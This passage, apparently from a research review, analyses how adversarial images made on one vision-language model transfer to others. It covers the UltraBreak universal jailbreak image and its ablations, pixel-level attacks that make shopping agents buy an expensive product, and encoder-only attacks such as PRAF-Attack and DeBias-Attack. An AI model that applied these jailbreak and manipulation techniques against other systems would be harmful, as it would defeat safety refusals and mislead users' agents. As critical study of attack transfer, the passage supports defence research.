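On 100 images, the patches that VT-Attack disturbed most matched Grad-ECLIP's map poorly, with an overlap score of 0.130 and a rank correlation of 0.05. The group's own attack scored 0.294 and 0.60. Because that attack is designed to follow Grad-ECLIP's map, the higher scores confirm that it follows the map as intended but are not independent evidence that the map is right.

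The group got better evidence by changing only how their attack distributes its pixel changes, while keeping the average allowed change the same. When they concentrated the changes on the patches that support the caption instead of spreading them evenly, the success rate rose from 48.8% to 55.4% on LLaVA, from 31.2% to 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 35.4% to 41.2% on InternVL3.

Concentrating the changes also allows larger ones in some patches, which could help whichever patches are chosen. A control could concentrate the changes just as strongly on random patches, or on the patches that receive the most attention in the surrogate. If only the caption's patches produced the gain, the group's explanation would be much stronger.

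### Changing the similarity on purpose

A link between feature similarity and attack transfer could have a common cause. Two VLMs with the same language model and training data will have similar features, but attacks may transfer between them because of something else they share. To test whether similarity itself affects transfer, researchers have to change the similarity while keeping as much else as possible the same.

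*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* used imitation training to bring language models' representations closer together. *AnchorRep* (2026) instead proposes to defend language models by pushing their representations away from those of other models. It supplements CKA with scores that focus on harmful requests, including one for how similarly two models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Such a score may be more useful for jailbreaks than CKA on everyday pictures, which doesn't measure how a model decides whether to refuse.

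Direct evidence also shows that CKA can miss what determines a model's behaviour. *One Modality to Forget Them All* studies unlearning, which here means training a VLM to stop complying with harmful requests. After text-only unlearning, the success rate of harmful requests made through images fell from 86% to 1% in LLaVA, but the CKA between its representations of those images before and after training was still 0.95. In the other five combinations of model and experiment, a stronger effect on images went with a lower CKA. This is a different kind of transfer, from text to images within one model.

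For image attacks, the corresponding experiment would use two VLMs with the same frozen encoder and language model but separately trained projectors. Researchers would train one projector to imitate the other on ordinary pictures, give a control copy the same amount of training without imitation, and then test full-model and encoder-only images on both copies. If imitation helped the full-model images much more than the encoder-only ones, the mismatch between projectors would explain much of the contrast between the two kinds of attack. If the projectors became nearly identical on ordinary pictures and the full-model images still failed to transfer, similarity on ordinary pictures would be the wrong thing to measure.

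Such an experiment would cover only VLMs with a projector, as nearly all the measurements so far do. Models such as Chameleon have no projector, so researchers would have to compare their image tokenizers and early layers instead.

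## Cases where full or fused models do transfer

A few adversarial images made on a complete VLM do transfer to other models, so the projector and the language model do not always tie an image to its surrogate. Other results only look like exceptions, because the paper names a VLM as the surrogate but the attack uses only that VLM's vision encoder. The two cases can be told apart by checking where the attacker computes the loss.

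### A jailbreak made on one complete VLM

The clearest exception is UltraBreak, a universal image from *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. Kaiyuan Cui and colleagues (not the Cui whose attack Zhang's group tested) optimized it on a single VLM, Qwen2-VL-7B. Their loss depends on the words the whole model produces, so the gradient passes through the language model, the projector and the encoder. The image has no perturbation budget and can look like anything, as in Schaeffer's experiments.

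The group optimized the image to keep working when it was shifted, rotated or resized, and penalized abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They also changed the loss to reward answers with a similar meaning to the target reply, rather than only the exact reply. They added fixed wording to each request to encourage the model to comply, so some of the success could come from the text.

The table shows results for versions of the attack with parts left out. It gives the percentage of harmful requests that a judge model considered fulfilled, on two sets of requests. "Others" is the average for Qwen-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.6 and GLM-4.1V.

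| Version | SafeBench, surrogate | SafeBench, others | AdvBench, surrogate | AdvBench, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added wording, no image | 15.9 | 40.8 | 10.2 | 25.5 |
| Image without constraints | 89.8 | 52.0 | 63.3 | 29.9 |
| Constrained image, exact-reply loss | 72.4 | 55.8 | 57.7 | 40.2 |
| Full method | 81.6 | 71.8 | 72.7 | 57.6 |

The first row is the right baseline for measuring the image's effect. On AdvBench, the wording alone raised the other models' average from about 6% to 25.5%, almost entirely because LLaVA-1.6 went from 21% to 91%. Over that baseline, the image still adds about 31 points on SafeBench and 32 on AdvBench.

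The unconstrained image overfitted, adding only 11 points on the other models on SafeBench and 4 on AdvBench. Kaiyuan Cui's group attributed much of the earlier failure to the exact-reply loss, but in their AdvBench results the constraints alone added 15 points, while the looser loss alone added 4. The two together added 32.

The answers were also intelligible. StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, scores how specific and convincing a harmful answer is from 0 to 1. The four other models averaged 0.45 on AdvBench, compared with 0.06 without an attack. Without LLaVA-1.6, where the wording may explain the result, the averages were 0.34 and 0.02. Schaeffer's group used a similar graded measure when they found no transfer between ordinary pairs of VLMs.

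The evidence on commercial models is more limited. Across GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 32.3%. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 50 requests per model. If so, the attack added five to seven successes on each. All three models are small, and the group left out the most harmful requests and did not test the wording alone.

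The constraints led the optimization to produce patterns resembling letters and shapes, which may explain the transfer. Kaiyuan Cui and colleagues argue that VLMs respond to such patterns in similar ways because they all learn to read text in pictures. Results from FigStep, an older attack that uses no gradients and simply writes the harmful request in the picture, support this. FigStep averaged 66.5% on SafeBench across five open models, compared with 71.1% for UltraBreak and 40.6% for no attack, though it needs a new picture for each request while UltraBreak uses one for all. Writing may be the closest thing a jailbreak has to a target picture, since different models already interpret it the same way.

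### Shopping agents and a mixed loss

In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (April 2026), Jiachen Qian and Zhaolu Kang attacked shopping agents, which are VLMs that look at a screenshot of an online shop and click on a product. The user asks for the cheapest item, but the attacker, a merchant, has altered the photograph of an expensive one to make the agent click on it instead.

The loss has two parts. One is the negative log-likelihood of a click on the expensive product, with gradients through the complete VLM. The other uses only the vision encoder, and moves the photograph's features toward those of cheap goods. The attack is therefore a mixture of a full-model and an encoder-only attack. With a budget of 8/255 and 200 shopping scenarios, it had these success rates on GPT-4o:

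| Surrogates | Success on GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|
| None (unaltered picture) | 2 |
| Qwen-VL | 13 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 16 |
| Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 | 41 |
| The same two and MiniGPT-4 | 43 |
| The same three and InternVL | 45 |

The joint attack on two surrogates must have worked in many scenarios where neither single-surrogate attack did. Even if the two single-surrogate attacks had never succeeded in the same scenario, together they would have covered only 29%. Full VLMs can evidently form a useful ensemble without being near-copies of each other, although only ensembles of near-copies helped Schaeffer's group. Adding the third and fourth surrogates made a difference of four scenarios each, too few to show that they helped.

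It is less clear that the language model's gradient caused the transfer. Qian and Kang tested the two parts of the loss separately only on an open-weight agent, not on GPT-4o. On that agent, the attack succeeded 45% of the time with the click loss alone, 39% with the feature loss alone, and 82% with both. In the same shopping test, they also ran X-Transfer, Huang's encoder-only attack. It reached 36% on GPT-4o and 32% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 41% and 39% for their own ensemble, so most of the transfer was possible without a language model in the loss.

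The goal was also fairly easy to achieve. Each scenario has one expensive product and one cheap one, so an agent picking at random would choose the expensive one half the time. An image could therefore succeed 41% or 45% of the time just by making GPT-4o ignore the prices. Random noise succeeded only 7% of the time on the open agent, so not every disturbance has this effect.

The attack's success rate fell from 82% on CLIP ViT-L/14 to 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The 82% is the same as the result on the open agent, so part of the drop may come from losing access to the model's weights. Qian and Kang call this comparison preliminary and list the dependence on CLIP as a limitation. In the commercial tests, the model saw one screenshot and answered with one click, and the attacker knew the page layout. They warn that these results don't estimate how often a deployed agent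 would buy the wrong product.

*LingoLoop Attack* (2025) reports transfer for a different goal, making a VLM's answers needlessly long to waste computation. On 50 photographs, images made on Qwen2.5-VL-7B led GPT-4o to produce 22.7% more words, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 30.6% more, than images from an earlier attack of the same kind. These figures compare two attacks, not an attack with ordinary pictures. The loss presumably involves the language model, since the length of an answer is a property of the text. A weak effect also counts here, because an answer can be lengthened by any amount, whereas Bailey's group needed one exact sentence.

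### VLMs that supply only an encoder

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced MPCAttack in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. It is not a full-model attack, although one of its surrogates is a VLM, InternVL3-1B. The researchers added InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 to CLIP because the three models were trained in different ways. They argue that each kind of training captures only part of a picture's meaning, and that an image optimized on models with one kind of training overfits to it.

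MPCAttack's loss compares the image-encoder features of the altered picture with those of the source and target pictures. InternVL3's language model captions the source and target, and CLIP's text encoder turns those captions into additional features. But no gradient passes through the language model, and the loss doesn't depend on what it would write about the altered picture. MPCAttack is therefore an encoder-only attack, as is PRAF-Attack, which uses the same surrogates. Wang and colleagues, who developed PRAF-Attack, describe InternVL3-1B as a vision encoder derived from a VLM.

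In Li and Xu's ablation, removing any of the three kinds of surrogate lowered the success rate, and removing CLIP lowered it most. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP2 also made transfer worse, while replacing DINOv2 with the newer DINOv3 made little difference. Using a larger version of InternVL3 helped, but the larger model also wrote the captions, so the gain could have come from either the larger surrogate or its captions.

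Wang's group added InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 as extra surrogates to each of three older attacks that normally use only CLIP encoders. The table gives success rates in percent before and after the addition, with InternVL3-78B listed separately from the average of the other five open models.

| Attack | InternVL3-78B | Average of five others |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 43.1 → 66.1 | 59.0 → 68.5 |
| FOA-Attack | 48.2 → 67.2 | 62.9 → 73.6 |
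| M-Attack-V2 | 65.3 → 76.2 | 76.2 → 79.2 |

The gains are largest on InternVL3-78B, a much larger model from the same family as the added VLM, so some of the benefit probably comes from using a surrogate closer to the target model. Family membership can't be the whole explanation, because the gains on InternVL3.5-14B, from the family's next generation, were no larger than those on unrelated models. Wang and colleagues always added InternVL3 and DINOv2 together, so their test can't separate the two models' contributions.

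The optimization method mattered more than the choice of surrogates. With the same five surrogates, M-Attack averaged 68.1% across all six models, while PRAF-Attack averaged 87.7%. O-Attack, the strongest attack in tests by Nie's group, uses three CLIP encoders and no part of a VLM.

### ALBEF and the correction of surrogate bias

ALBEF is an older model with an image encoder and a text encoder, followed by layers that fuse their features. In June 2026, Yu, Cao and colleagues used it as a surrogate for attacks on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 (*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*). Their loss is the similarity between the outputs of the two encoders and does not use the fusion layers, so this is not evidence that fused models transfer.

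It does show that attacks on encoders overfit too. In a first experiment, Yu's group optimized separate perturbations on a CLIP encoder using real pictures, random noise, and the average of all the pictures in the dataset, then added each perturbation to real pictures. All three kinds worked on the CLIP surrogate, even though noise and the average picture have almost no content. The perturbations from those two inputs transferred worse than the first kind to ALBEF and its close relative TCL, but held up better on another CLIP model. A gradient evidently contains a part that reflects the surrogate's own tendencies and has little to do with the picture.

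Their method, DeBias-Attack, tries to remove that part. At each step it computes a gradient g for the attack on the real picture and a reference gradient r, using a perturbation it has optimized on a nearly contentless image. It then replaces g with

g − β · max(g · r, 0) / ‖r‖² · r

where β sets how much of the shared component to remove. Yu and colleagues show that, to first order, the correction raises the attack's effect on a target model if r points against that model's own gradient. If r is merely irrelevant to the target model, removing it changes nothing to first order, although within a fixed perturbation budget it may leave more room for useful changes.

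In its ablation, the group made the attack on ALBEF and tested whether a CLIP model could still find the right caption for a picture. The attack also changes one word of the caption. Its success rate rose from 56.9% without the correction to 70.1% at the best strength, but fell to 63.9% when the correction removed the whole shared component. On TCL the correction didn't help, with success rates of 93.3% without it and 91.9% with it. This would be expected if close relatives share the surrogate's quirks, but the paper's main results give 97.7% for what appears to be the same attack on TCL, so the small decline may not be real.

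Yu's group compared DeBias-Attack with SA-AET, an earlier attack that also used ALBEF, on commercial models. DeBias-Attack raised the success rate from 58.7% to 67.5% on GPT-4o and from 52.7% to 67.7% on Claude 3.5. An attack counts as successful if CLIP rates the match between picture and description below the average for unaltered pictures. Roughly half of all descriptions of unaltered pictures would normally fall below that average too, so SA-AET's rates may be barely better than no attack.

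The similarity scores also suggest a small effect. Under DeBias-Attack, they averaged 0.33 on GPT-4o and 0.30 on Claude 3.5. Ordinary captions scored about the same in the tests of VT-Attack, which lowered the scores of some open models to below 0.21, though the two sets of scores may come from different CLIP models. The improvement over SA-AET is probably real, since DeBias-Attack gave the lower similarity on 576 pictures with GPT-4o and the higher on only 347. But most of the descriptions probably still fit their pictures.

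*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) also uses ALBEF and reports much higher rates, including 70.6% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 94.1% on a version of LLaVA. An older attack, SGA, reached 68.6% on GPT-4.1 mini and 47.4% on GPT-5 mini in the same kind of test. Each model had to judge whether a picture and its caption matched, after the attack had altered both. A model that answered "no" might have read the altered caption correctly, so the rates are weak evidence of the altered images' effect.

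### Remedies for both kinds of attack

UltraBreak and the mixed attack on shopping agents are the remaining cases where the gradient passed through a language model and the image still worked on other models. They transferred because of techniques that encoder-only attacks also use. Shifting and resizing the UltraBreak image during optimization has much the same effect as M-Attack's random crops, and the ensemble of Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 serves the same purpose as ensembles of CLIP encoders. Yuan and colleagues describe their gradient filter as a technique for ensembles because it does not bring the same improvement with a single encoder.

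Loosening the goal also helps both kinds of attack. UltraBreak accepts any reply with roughly the right meaning. PRAF-Attack ignores the patches that match the target picture worst, and its coarse-to-fine schedule keeps early steps from fitting fine detail. In an ablation by Wang's group on 100 pairs of pictures, the average success rate on five models fell from 81.4% to 76.2% when the attack had to match every patch, and to 77.6% when it started from the detailed picture. The rate fell much further, to 62.8%, when the attack did not match intermediate layers.

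UltraBreak's constraints act only on the image, and they helped a full-model attack transfer even though the gradient still passed through the same projector and language model. Those components therefore do not make transfer impossible. A large part of the earlier failure must have been ordinary overfitting, which also affects attacks on a single CLIP encoder.

Full-model attacks may still overfit more, because the image can also exploit quirks of the projector, the language model and the prompt. The shared remedies don't show whether this happens, since random crops would help whether the quirks lie in the encoder or in the language model. None of these studies ran the matched experiment on a single VLM.
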